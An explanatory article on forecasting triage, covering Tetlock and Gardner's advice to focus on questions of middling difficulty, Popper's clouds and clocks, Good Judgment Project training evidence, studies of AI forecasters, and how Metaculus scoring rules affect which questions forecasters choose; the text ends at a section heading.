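# Triage in forecasting: choosing the questions where effort pays

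## What the first commandment says and where it comes from

In forecasting, triage means deciding which questions deserve work, and how much. It is the first of the "Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters", an appendix to Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015). Tetlock is a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania and Gardner is a journalist. They advise forecasters to skip questions they can answer with a rule of thumb and questions nobody can answer, and to work on the ones in between.

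The book grew out of the Good Judgment Project (GJP), which Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers launched in 2011. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, had set up a tournament in which five university-based teams competed to forecast world events, such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. Over four years IARPA posed nearly 500 questions, most with a time frame of between a month and a year, and the GJP gathered more than a million forecasts from over 20,000 volunteers. It beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. Tetlock calls the best 2% or so of the volunteers superforecasters.

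These forecasters gave probabilities, and a natural starting point is the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Suppose that 10 of 40 presidents who faced mass protests lost office within a year. The base rate is 25%, and someone who knows nothing else about the next such president can forecast that. The Brier score grades forecasts by the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over questions, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.25 scores 0.0625 if the president survives and 0.5625 if the president falls. If one president in four falls, the average is 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. The GJP used an older version of the score, which adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer. This doubles these figures and gives a scale from 0 to 2. *The Psychology of Intelligence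 Analysis* (2015), by Mellers, Stone and colleagues, explains this version.

### The advice and its examples

The commandment begins, "Focus on questions where your hard work is likely to pay off". On a clocklike question, a simple rule of thumb gets a forecaster close to the right answer, so further work adds little. On a cloudlike question, "even fancy statistical models can't beat the dart-throwing chimp". The chimp is an old joke about Tetlock's own research, a study that ran from 1984 to 2004 and found that the average expert did little better than random guessing on many political and economic questions. Effort improves a forecast most on questions between these two extremes, in what Tetlock and Gardner call the Goldilocks zone of difficulty.

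*Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016), a *Harvard Business Review* article with the same title as the book, restates the advice for managers with everyday examples. Life insurers can set premiums from mortality tables, and nobody gains by adding personal judgment to them. Nobody can say when the next game-changing technology will come out of a Silicon Valley garage. In the "sweet spot" between these extremes are problems such as the commercial prospects of a drug in clinical trials, where data help but somebody still has to weigh them. So a clocklike question may well deserve a forecast, but not much of a forecaster's time.

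The book's main example of a cloudlike question is who will win the 2028 US presidential election, asked twelve years ahead. Tetlock and Gardner advise against trying to answer it. They compare it to forecasting the 1952 election in 1940, when the eventual winner, Dwight Eisenhower, was an unknown army colonel. Anyone who thinks they could have picked him, they suggest, has a bad case of hindsight bias, the habit of seeing past events as more foreseeable than they were. Elsewhere in the book, in a passage AI Impacts quotes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Tetlock says he knows of no evidence that anyone can forecast geopolitics or economics ten years out, beyond the very obvious. In his earlier research, experts' accuracy had declined toward chance by five years.

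Nearer elections are harder to sort. Tetlock and Gardner write that in March 2015 nobody could be very confident about who would win in 2016, but one could at least narrow the field to a few plausible contenders. Few shortlists drawn up that month would have included the eventual winner, Donald Trump, who did not declare his candidacy until June. The 2028 election, which they told readers to leave alone, is now less than two years away, about as far off as the 2016 election was when they saw some hope of forecasting it. A forecaster therefore has to repeat the sorting as time passes.

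A forecaster can get triage wrong by failing to try a predictable question or by wasting time on an unpredictable one. Tetlock and Gardner leave it to the reader to judge which mistake is worse in a given situation. The consequences vary enormously. An intelligence agency that writes off a foreseeable coup loses far more than a hobbyist who spends an evening on exchange rates. They also concede that people usually find out how unpredictable something is only after working on it for a while, so some wasted effort is unavoidable.

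### Popper's clouds and clocks

The image comes from the philosopher Karl Popper's 1965 lecture "Of Clouds and Clocks". *Clouds, Clocks, and the Study of Politics* (Almond and Genco, 1977) sets out the argument at length. Popper imagines a line with clouds, the most disorderly systems, at one end and clocks, the most regular, at the other. The solar system, pendulums and motor cars are near the clock end. A swarm of gnats is near the cloud end. Each gnat flies at random, except that it turns back when it strays too far from the rest. Popper also puts the weather and human societies near the cloud end, and individual people perhaps a little closer to the middle.

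Popper wanted to know how human freedom could fit into a physical world. After Newton, most thinkers came to believe that every cloud was really a clock that nobody yet understood. After quantum theory arrived in the 1920s, the dominant view became that every clock is to some degree a cloud. Neither picture satisfied Popper, because a random decision is no more rational than one fixed in advance. *Freedom And Plastic Control* (2020) retells an example from the physicist Arthur Compton, whose audience trusted him to turn up for a lecture on the agreed date despite what he called the "great physical improbability" of it. Popper's answer was "plastic control", in which aims, promises and theories guide what people do without forcing them, since people can criticise and drop their theories.

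Tetlock and Gardner use Popper's image of clocks and clouds but don't take up the problem of freedom. Their opening chapter, which does not mention Popper, ties the clock to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that could compute the whole future from the present, and the cloud to Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist behind the "butterfly effect". They treat the choice between a clocklike and a cloudlike reality as a false dichotomy, since predictability depends on what one wants to predict, how far ahead and in what circumstances. Popper placed weather near the cloud end, yet forecasts one or two days ahead are quite accurate, while those eight days ahead are not. Because a single system can produce both easy and hopeless questions, a forecaster has to sort the questions.

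Popper needed the middle of the line for rational behaviour, which is neither random nor mechanical. Tetlock and Gardner instead use it for questions where another hour of work improves the forecast. Which questions those are depends partly on who does the work and with what tools.

Almond and Genco, who brought Popper's image into political science, argue that political regularities decay quickly because people remember and learn. Research on American elections in the 1950s and early 1960s explained votes by party loyalty and the candidates' image. Later studies, using data from the 1930s and the late 1960s, found that voters in those periods cared much more about issues. If Almond and Genco are right, a rule of thumb that makes a political question clocklike can stop working, and a forecaster who no longer pays attention to such questions will be late to notice.

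### What the training experiment tested

The GJP did teach triage. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) describe a training module that took less than an hour and was called CHAMPS KNOW, with one letter per guideline. The S was added in the third year of the tournament as "Select the right questions to answer", which advised forecasters to seek out subjects where they had a comparative advantage. A year later the team reworded it as "Select the right level of effort to devote to each question", which Chang and colleagues describe as a clearer account of "cognitive triage". Under the new wording, a forecaster can answer a question but spend only two minutes on it.

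To test the module, the GJP randomly assigned volunteers to training or a control group. Each year, both groups could choose which of 100 to 150 questions to answer, and the analysis included only people who had attempted more than 30. Trained forecasters did better in all four years, as the Brier scores below show (on the 0-to-2 scale).

| Tournament year | Guideline on triage | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
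|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2011–12) | none | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 (2012–13) | none | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 (2013–14) | select the right questions | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 (2014–15) | select the right level of effort | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The differences were statistically significant in every year, including on scores that Chang and colleagues standardised within each question so that nobody gained by picking easy ones. (A separate module on imagining scenarios, which the GJP tried only in year 1, did about as well, at 11%.)

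The gains were smaller in the two years when the training included triage. This is only weak evidence against triage, since the team also changed the format in year 3, added a module on political reasoning and took in forecasters from rival teams, and the questions were new every year. Tetlock and Gardner write in the book that a tutorial of about sixty minutes improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and that their appendix summarises its concepts. But that figure fits the first two years, when the tutorial did not cover choosing questions.

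In year 4 Chang and colleagues also asked trained forecasters to tick which guidelines lay behind each explanation they wrote. Forecasters ticked the triage guideline on 330 of 6,714 explanations. The accompanying forecasts had an average standardised score of 0.26, better than the 0.37 for explanations with no box ticked, but triage had no statistically significant association with accuracy (p = 0.29). The comparison classes guideline did have a significant association, with an average score of 0.17. I would not read much into the triage result in either direction, partly because forecasters who skip a question write no explanation, so the boxes cannot record that choice.

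How people spread their forecasts across questions may be better evidence of triage. In year 3, trained forecasters made 4.27 forecasts per question, compared with 1.90 in the control group, although the totals per person were nearly equal (113 and 118). The trained forecasters seem to have returned more often to fewer questions, and people who did so were more accurate. But the link between training and this habit fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), and in year 4 the gap shrank to 3.11 against 2.53 and the links disappeared. Returning to a question also lets a forecaster take in later news, which helps whether or not the question was a good choice.

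So the GJP never tested triage separately from the rest of the training. Chang and colleagues say they designed the training to win the tournament, and they leave isolating the effect of each guideline to future research. Good Judgment, the forecasting company that Tetlock co-founded, describes the commandments as behaviours "experimentally demonstrated" to boost accuracy. The experiment supports that claim for the training as a whole, but not for the first commandment alone. Later explanations of the GJP's success don't include triage either. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) credit talent-spotting, training, teamwork, elite teams and the method of combining forecasts. AI Impacts lists fifteen factors associated with good forecasting, and the choice of questions is not among them.

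### Oil prices, and the complaint about balance

Tetlock and Gardner are also inconsistent about oil prices. In the first commandment, they say oil prices and currency markets have a well-deserved reputation for being radically unpredictable. In the second, on breaking hard problems into parts, they list oil prices among the seemingly impossible subjects that superforecasters manage to quantify.

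Both can be true, because "oil prices" is a subject rather than a specific question. Mellers and colleagues discuss a tournament question about whether Brent crude futures for November 2011 would exceed $115 a barrel by a given date. A numerate forecaster would see, without any insight into where oil was heading, that the answer depended partly on how close the price already was to $115 and how often it had moved that far in the time available. Once a forecaster knows this method, the question starts to look clocklike, because a short calculation gives most of the answer. Someone who applied the first commandment to whole subjects would have skipped this question.

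On the forum LessWrong, where a member had posted a transcription of the appendix, one commenter called the advice "exceedingly useless". The commenter wrote that most of the suggestions tell people to balance two extremes without giving enough context to work out where the balance is. The transcriber replied that each commandment corresponds to a chapter of the book, where Tetlock did the modelling behind it, but conceded that the book had not done much to improve his own calibration (the match between his stated probabilities and how often things happened).

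The reply doesn't help much with triage. The chapter on clocks and clouds calls separating the predictable from the unpredictable "difficult work" but offers no test for doing it. It gives the example of meteorologists, who know roughly where their forecasts stop being useful because they make many of them, check them and revise their methods. Tetlock and Gardner make the same point at the end of the appendix. Their tenth commandment compares forecasting to riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a manual, and an eleventh tells readers not to treat the commandments as commandments, because guidelines are the best anyone can do.

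That is a fair answer for most of the list, since an overconfident forecaster will eventually see the problem in their scores. It works less well for triage, even though there are ways to estimate a question's difficulty in advance. A forecaster who spends a week on a hopeless question can learn from the poor score, but one who skips a question that a week's work would have answered gets no score and may never find out about the mistake unless another forecaster did the work.

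## How to tell whether effort will pay on a question

Whether effort pays depends on how far a forecast is from the best one the evidence supports, and the Brier score makes this exact. Let *p* be the probability a forecaster would reach after finding and properly weighing all the available evidence, and let *f* be the forecast they actually give. If the event happens, which it does with probability *p*, they score (1 − *f*)². If it doesn't, they score *f*². Weighting the two scores by their probabilities and simplifying gives

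expected Brier score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

Effort can shrink only (*f* − *p*)², the forecaster's error, and not *p*(1 − *p*), the uncertainty in the question itself. The table shows what a forecaster gains by moving from *f* to *p* on three invented questions.

| Question | *f* | *p* | Expected Brier score at *f* | Expected Brier score at *p* | Gain | Gain in log score (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
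| Clocklike | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.0014 | 0.0010 | 0.0004 | 1.6 |
| Cloudlike | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Middling | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 34 |

A forecaster therefore can't judge from uncertainty alone whether work will improve a forecast. The cloudlike question is as uncertain as a question can be, and work on it gains nothing. The middling question is nearly as uncertain even after the work, with an expected score of 0.21, but the work has removed a large error. The forecaster may notice the benefit only over many questions, because three times in ten the event doesn't happen, and then the careful forecast of 0.7 scores 0.49, worse than the 0.09 for a careless forecast of 0.3.

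The last column uses the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened (higher is better). The gain on the middling question is more than 400 times the gain on the clocklike one under the Brier score, but only about 21 times under the log score. Moving a forecast from 2% to 0.1% gains 1.9 points in the 999 cases out of 1,000 where nothing happens and loses about 300 points in the one where something does, for an average gain of 1.6 points. Near-certain questions therefore still have some value under the log score, provided the forecaster has grounds for the extra certainty.

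### A short first pass

A forecaster doesn't know *p* before doing the work. Tetlock and Gardner concede that people often learn how hard a question is only by trying it. A forecaster can therefore make a short first pass, then decide whether to continue. In a few minutes, they can read the resolution criteria (the written rules for settling the question), write down a rough probability and consider how more work might change it.

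Suppose a forecaster's first pass gives a 0.3 chance that a parliament will pass a bill by the end of the year, and the legislative timetable is online. The forecaster thinks there is a one-in-four chance that reading the timetable will raise the forecast to 0.9, and that otherwise it will lower it to 0.1. (The expected moves up and down have to balance, because a forecaster who expects to end up with a higher forecast should already have one.) The expected gain is the average squared move, 0.25 × 0.6² + 0.75 × 0.2² = 0.12, which is well worth ten minutes. If everything the forecaster can think of reading would only move the forecast to 0.25 or 0.35, the expected gain is 0.0025 and further reading is not worth the time.

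A study of AI systems outside forecasting suggests how much this kind of information matters. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) studied how to divide a fixed number of attempts by a language model among problems in mathematics, code and formal proof. An extra attempt helped most on problems of intermediate difficulty, so the best plan gave few attempts to the hopeless ones, but using it required knowing which problems were solvable. An adaptive method guided by a related model's past results on the same problems raised the share solved in the hardest set from 14% to 27%. Without such a guide, no method Bae tried did better than giving every problem equal turns. Forecasters depend even more on what they can learn about difficulty beforehand, because they can't check each answer immediately as Bae's models could.

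### Signs to check

A good base rate is the easiest sign to look for, because it limits how much more work can help. If a forecast of *f* is well founded, even perfect foresight gains no more than *f*(1 − *f*) on average, which is about 0.02 for a forecast of 2% and 0.24 for one of 40%. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) noticed that questions about whether a big institution will carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolve no. Someone who knows this can give a low probability and move on, unless the first pass turns up something unusual, such as a final vote already scheduled.

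Whether a question is worth the effort also depends on how soon it closes. *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, by Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, analysed 133 questions from the Good Judgment Project and estimated that all but one became easier as the closing date approached. A question that looks too hard to forecast today may be worth revisiting in two months.

If people are trading on the outcome, the market price already reflects much of what they know, and copying it takes seconds. Bosse and colleagues say that, within reasonable limits, nobody should expect to beat efficient market prices systematically. Their example of a question that doesn't reward skill is the price of Apple shares on a future date. But not every market is efficient. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes an AI forecasting system, AuditForecast, whose Brier scores on 90 questions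 that closed in May 2026 were substantially better than those implied by prices on Polymarket, a prediction market. Ninety questions from one month is a small sample, but the result is a reason to hesitate before treating every price as final.

The best reason to keep working on a question is evidence that other forecasters haven't used. Rereading headlines that everyone has seen adds little. Bosse and colleagues found that most AI agents struggled to use databases that require filling in a search form and to pick exact figures out of long PDF documents. One of their questions asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. A person who opened the list and counted past additions might well have had evidence that the bots (AI systems that research and submit forecasts without a human) lacked.

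### Where the cloud begins

Experts' accuracy declined only slightly over longer horizons in the research behind Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the source of his remark that it declined toward chance by five years. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review of past forecasting exercises by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reports that on forecasts one to two years ahead, experts' probabilities were off from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points and predicted about 16% of the variation in outcomes. On longer forecasts, mostly three to five years ahead, the figures were about 16 points and 13%. Experts were weak at both ranges, so it is hard to find a point in these numbers beyond which events become unpredictable.

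In the Good Judgment Project (GJP), how far ahead people could forecast usefully depended on who was forecasting. According to Open Philanthropy, ordinary forecasters were roughly no better than chance at landing on the right side of 50% about 375 days before a question closed. Superforecasters did much better than chance at that range, and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. In a class transcribed by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that superforecasters could see about as well 400 days ahead as regular forecasters could 80 days ahead. He added that on his earlier five-year questions, the forecasters who beat chance still didn't beat simple extrapolation.

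Some questions remain predictable over much longer periods. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997, covering the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasters judged which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The table compares their Brier scores with the scores from always forecasting the true frequency for the period, which nobody could have known at the time.

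| Years ahead | Nuclear: base rate | Nuclear: non-experts | Nuclear: experts | Borders: base rate | Borders: non-experts | Borders: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear questions were clocklike at five years. Only one of the 42 resolved yes, and experts could not improve on the base rate. At ten and 25 years, more countries had become nuclear powers, and knowing the subject helped a lot. Over 25 years, experts gave an average of 72% to the countries that did become declared nuclear powers and 9% to the others, compared with 52% and 13% from non-experts. So a longer horizon can move a question from the clocklike range into the Goldilocks zone, at least when the event is rare and builds up slowly. On border questions, both groups beat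 the base rate, but experts did no better than non-experts.

Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, so the results are weak evidence about long-range questions in general. The nuclear result is based on 15 experts and three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country, so the study measures what years of specialist knowledge add, which may differ from what an extra evening of research adds. When Tetlock and colleagues extended the trend, forecasts about borders became no better than 50–50 guessing just after 50 years, but an extrapolation from three horizons isn't very reliable.

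### Difficulty and discrimination

Average scores show which questions people got wrong, but not which ones rewarded skill. To separate the two, researchers have borrowed item response theory from educational testing, where examiners use it to find out which exam questions tell strong students from weak ones. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, start from a standard version:

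probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the person's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, or how well it separates skilled people from unskilled ones. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of being right. If *a* is 3, a person one unit above the difficulty has a 95% chance and a person one unit below has a 5% chance. If *a* is 0.3, the chances are 57% and 43%, so we learn almost nothing about either person's ability from their answer.

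Forecasters give probabilities rather than right or wrong answers, so Bo and colleagues rounded the forecasts to six levels and built the Brier score into the model. They estimated ability, difficulty and discrimination together, using 241 very active GJP forecasters and 157 questions. Discrimination, or how well a question separates good forecasters from bad ones, ranged from 0.04 to 10.43 and had little to do with difficulty (correlation 0.17). Questions with bad average scores tended to have low discrimination. The model fitted 22 questions badly, and their discrimination averaged only 0.3. Thirteen of those 22 ended in a change from the status quo, compared with 32 of all 157. Good and bad forecasters alike tended to miss surprising events.

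Merkle and colleagues found the same tendency, though a weak one, when two experts rated how surprising each outcome had been. The method is of limited use for triage because it needs many forecasts and a known outcome, and nobody can tell in advance which outcomes will be surprising. The 22 questions that fit the model badly also had no obvious topic or length in common that would help someone spot the next one. The model's ability estimates explained 39% of the variation in how accurate 130 of the forecasters were the following year, compared with 37% for their past Brier scores.

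### Questions built to reward effort

Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch tried to sort questions automatically and in advance. They needed a large set of questions for testing AI forecasters, and they wanted each one to be "difficult", meaning that expected performance should increase with the intelligence and effort a forecaster applies, "up to high levels of both". This definition closely matches the Goldilocks zone, since it excludes both coin tosses and near-certainties.

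In the autumn of 2025, researchers gave AI agents 2,500 pieces of text, most of them news articles and the rest explanations of revenue forecasts for large US companies. The agents searched the web and proposed one to seven questions from each text, 14,073 in all, and other agents added precise resolution criteria. Separate agents then graded every question on whether better research and judgment should improve the forecast, whether the wording was unambiguous, and whether an AI agent would be able to settle it later. The team kept only questions with top marks on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499, or about 11% of those proposed.

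The team had also planned to drop questions as trivial if a simple AI forecaster gave them a probability below 2% or above 98%, but kept them because there were so few. Human forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions. They accepted 75%, called 17% trivial or otherwise uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or flawed.

About 29% of the questions resolved yes, so someone who said 29% every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.207. All five models did better:

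| Model making the forecast | Model doing the research | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 |

Newer and larger models scored better. When two models worked from the same research, the difference in their scores came from judgment alone, and it reached 0.021 between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Mini.

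To test effort directly, Bosse and colleagues picked 500 of the questions at random and had an agent break each one into three to five smaller questions. GPT-5 researched and forecast these, and Gemini 3 Pro then used the results to make its final forecast on the original question. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. When the team redrew the sample at random 10,000 times, the forecasts with extra research scored better in 94.4% of the draws.

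This is decent but inconclusive evidence that more work helped. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.122 to 0.161 without the extra research, 0.115 to 0.149 with it). The extra research was also done two days after the original, so some of the gain could come from fresher news. The whole improvement came from calibration, and the forecasts made with extra research were slightly worse at telling events that happened from events that didn't. All the models overestimated the chance of yes, with average forecasts between 37% and 42%, so lowering every forecast might have captured some of the gain with almost no extra work.

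A bigger gap for triage is that Bosse and colleagues resolved and scored only the questions that survived the filters. The experiment suggests that effort improves forecasts on those questions on average. It doesn't show that effort would have helped less on the thousands that the filters threw out, so it doesn't test whether the filters can pick out questions in the Goldilocks zone.

### Different forecasters, different zones

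The GJP results on horizon suggest that some people can forecast questions that are cloudlike to others. The same seems to be true of AI systems. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 150 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, 25 in each of six categories. The models had no web access and answered each question twice, once from memory and once after a small amount of research, which consisted of reading up to ten news snippets from before the question opened. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with the news.

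| Category | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 68 → 56 | 68 → 40 | 64 → 44 | 52 → 56 |
| Finance | 44 → 56 | 48 → 52 | 40 → 68 | 56 → 60 |
| Geopolitics | 84 → 80 | 84 → 80 | 88 → 76 | 84 → 84 |
| Politics | 68 → 64 | 64 → 68 | 72 → 68 | 64 → 72 |
| Sports | 48 → 60 | 48 → 64 | 60 → 56 | 52 → 56 |
| Technology | 68 → 52 | 64 → 48 | 72 → 64 | 68 → 68 |

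News improved every model's forecasts on finance but made three models worse on entertainment and technology. GPT-5, the newest of the four, didn't lose accuracy in any category. In terms of the formula, reading the news moved some models' forecasts away from *p*. One model correctly predicted that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June 2025, then changed its answer after reading headlines that called such a rise "likely". On a question about when applications would open for an academic programme called MATS, the news led a model to confuse the programme with the Mid-America Trucking Show.

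These differences are fragile, because each question is worth four percentage points and GPT-5's gains amount to one or two questions per category. The models are also old, and no humans took part for comparison. Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores, but some of them can't be right. They give GPT-4.1 a score of 0.40 on geopolitics without news, where it answered 88% of the questions correctly. The worst possible score at that accuracy is 0.34, which would require 50% confidence in every right answer and full confidence in every wrong one. Most likely, the model sometimes reported its confidence in a "no" and the calculation treated that number as the probability of a "yes".

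The forecasting method matters as well as the model. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* compares AuditForecast, which breaks each question into parts and searches for the numbers it needs, with a simpler system that thinks and searches freely. Both used GPT-5.4 with reasoning effort set to low, medium or high. At low effort, the simpler system became much less accurate, while AuditForecast's accuracy held up fairly well. At medium and high effort, AuditForecast was also more accurate than the simpler system and used far fewer searches. Some questions that seem to need long hours may just need a better method, as the GJP's question about the price of Brent crude did.

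## How scoring rules change which questions are worth answering

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by giving their honest probability. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a website where volunteers and professionals forecast public events, uses a die roll to illustrate an improper rule, under which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened. Someone who thinks a six has a 17% chance would average 0.72 by saying so and 0.80 by saying 5%, so exaggerating improves their expected score. Brier and log scores are both proper, so exaggerating worsens the expected score under either of them.

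A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting their true beliefs on the questions they answer, but it doesn't govern which questions they choose. Even a perfect forecast has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the event's true probability and lower scores are better, so forecasters can improve their raw average by picking questions with near-certain answers. Someone who says 5% about events with a true probability of 2% has an expected score of 0.0205. Someone who gives exactly the right probability to events with a 40% chance has an expected score of 0.24, nearly twelve times as high. A leaderboard of raw averages would rank the first forecaster higher despite their less accurate probabilities. It would therefore reward forecasters for answering easy, clocklike questions and avoiding the Goldilocks zone of difficulty, where Tetlock and Gardner advise them to focus.

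### Comparing people on the same question

Raw average scores would have been unfair because the GJP's volunteers chose their own questions. When a forecaster skipped a question, the project filled in a score based on how others had done on it. If the filled-in score is the group's median, skipping a hard question doesn't help a typical forecaster, because the median on that question is bad too. Skipping still helps people who expect to do worse than the group and hurts those who expect to do better.

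Researchers who compare forecasters afterwards often standardise the scores instead. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), a study of people forecasting with help from data and statistical models, rescaled the Brier scores on each of 398 questions to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This removes differences in difficulty, but it also inflates tiny differences on clocklike questions. If half the forecasters say 2%, half say 5% and the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0004 and 0.0025. After standardising, the two groups are two standard deviations apart, exactly as far as if they had said 40% and 70%. A forecaster who knew about this method would have a reason to spend time refining forecasts that hardly matter.

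### Metaculus's baseline and peer scores

Metaculus bases its scores on the log score. Its baseline score compares a forecaster with someone who gives every outcome the same probability. For a yes-or-no question,

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ of the probability given to what happened)

Under Metaculus's baseline score, a forecast of 50% always scores 0. A forecast of 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't, which averages +28 when 80% is the right probability. An honest forecaster can expect about +92 on a question that is 99% certain and 0 on a coin toss. Metaculus awards one set of medals for the sum of baseline scores, which suits people who like to predict everything. For them, highly predictable questions are the best use of time on the site, because each one earns many points for a minute's work.

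The peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question. It is 100 times the average difference between the forecaster's log score and each of the others'.

| Forecast | Log score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.511 | −34.7 |
| 80% | −0.223 | +8.5 |
| 90% | −0.105 | +26.2 |

Peer scores on a question always add up to zero. If everyone says 98%, or everyone says 50% on a coin toss, everyone scores 0. A forecaster can therefore expect to gain peer points only where other people are wrong. On the middling question in the previous section, moving from 0.3 to 0.7 was worth 34 points. That is also the expected lead over rivals who stay at 0.3, but the lead disappears if they do the same reading.

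The peer score doesn't change the value of extra research on a question a forecaster has decided to answer, because the forecaster can't change the others' predictions. Without that research, they would fall 34 points behind. The peer score changes only whether answering is better than skipping.

Forecasters can also copy each other. Metaculus publishes a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Its average peer score is 14.8, according to Metaculus, and it has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. Copying it makes almost any question easy. To discourage this, Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question opens, by default for two or three days.

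Answering a question also takes more time than making the first forecast. Metaculus averages scores over the whole period a question is open and counts zero for the time before the first forecast. This rewards forecasting early, but an old forecast keeps being scored until the forecaster changes it. Metaculus concedes in a post about its scoring system that people who forget to update may score badly for lack of time rather than lack of judgment. Someone with a few hours a week might reasonably skip a promising question that needs watching every day.

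### Adding up or averaging

Metaculus ranks tournament forecasters by the sum of their peer scores, counting any question they skipped as zero. It gives some questions less weight, usually because their outcomes are closely related to those of other questions in the tournament. It divides the prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing.

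Suppose forecaster A answers 10 questions with an average peer score of +20, and forecaster B answers 100 with an average of +8. Both forecast for the full time each question is open.

| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 20 | 8 |
| Sum (tournament rank) | 200 | 800 |
| Square of the sum (prize share) | 40,000 | 640,000 |
| Average after filling up to 40 questions with zeros | 5 | 8 |
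| Sum divided by at least 30 (current medal rule) | 6.7 | 8 |

A wins only on the plain average, while B takes 16 times as much prize money. It is hard to tell who is the better forecaster, because luck could easily move A's average by 10 points and B's by 3 if peer scores vary by about 30 points from question to question.

Metaculus ran into this problem when it designed medals for people who prefer to concentrate on fewer questions. It first tried ranking users by their average peer score, but the winners were people who had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. It then required at least 30 questions, and the winners had answered between 30 and 40. When it changed the minimum, the new winners were again people who had answered only slightly more than required. Metaculus settled on adding imaginary questions with a score of zero until everyone had at least 40.

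Metaculus replaced that rule in 2024, according to its *Medals FAQ*. The site now divides the sum of a forecaster's peer scores by their total coverage, where coverage is the share of a question's lifetime for which they had a forecast standing. It treats any coverage total below 30 as 30. A would now need 13 questions at the same average to overtake B, compared with 17 under the old rule.

The change also removed a reason to avoid questions that were already open. Suppose a forecaster with an average of +20 over 40 questions joins another halfway through and does equally well from then on. The new question scores only +10 because the first half counts as zero. Under the old rule, this lowered the forecaster's average to 19.8. With coverage in the calculation, the average stays at 20.

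These rules lead to different decisions about the same question. When only the sum matters, a forecaster should answer whenever they expect a peer score above zero. The same is true under the medal rule until their coverage reaches 30. After that, they should answer only if they expect to score above their own average. Someone averaging +20 over 30 questions would lower that average to 19.7 by adding a question worth +10, even though they beat the other forecasters on it. Metaculus acknowledged this disincentive and raised the idea of letting people declare, before their first forecast on a question, that it shouldn't count towards their average.

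Squaring the totals gives tournament forecasters even more reason to answer every question. Ten more points add 4,100 to the square of A's total and 16,100 to the square of B's. But squaring can also reward gambling, because the expected square of a total equals the square of the expected total plus the total's variance. For someone who expects 15 points a question, with a standard deviation of 30, the variance adds 40% to the square of the expected total over 10 questions but only 1.3% over 300. This is presumably why Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions.

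An older Metaculus measure, the relative score, compared each forecaster with the community prediction instead of with other individuals. Most people scored below zero because the community prediction is very hard to beat. Metaculus found that this demoralised many of them and discouraged people from entering tournaments.

Results from the Metaculus Cup suggest that summing scores across questions leaves forecasters little room to skip questions. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) describes the Cup as a seasonal contest in which top humans and AI systems answer about fifty questions. Metaculus's own bots ranked 37th in summer 2025, 23rd in autumn 2025 and 33rd in spring 2026, according to its research summary (2026). Each 2025 Cup had more than 500 entrants, and the 2026 Cup had more than 1,100. The bots had exactly the same ranks among entrants who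 answered more than 75% of the questions, so everyone who finished above them had answered that many.

### Good forecasters answered more questions

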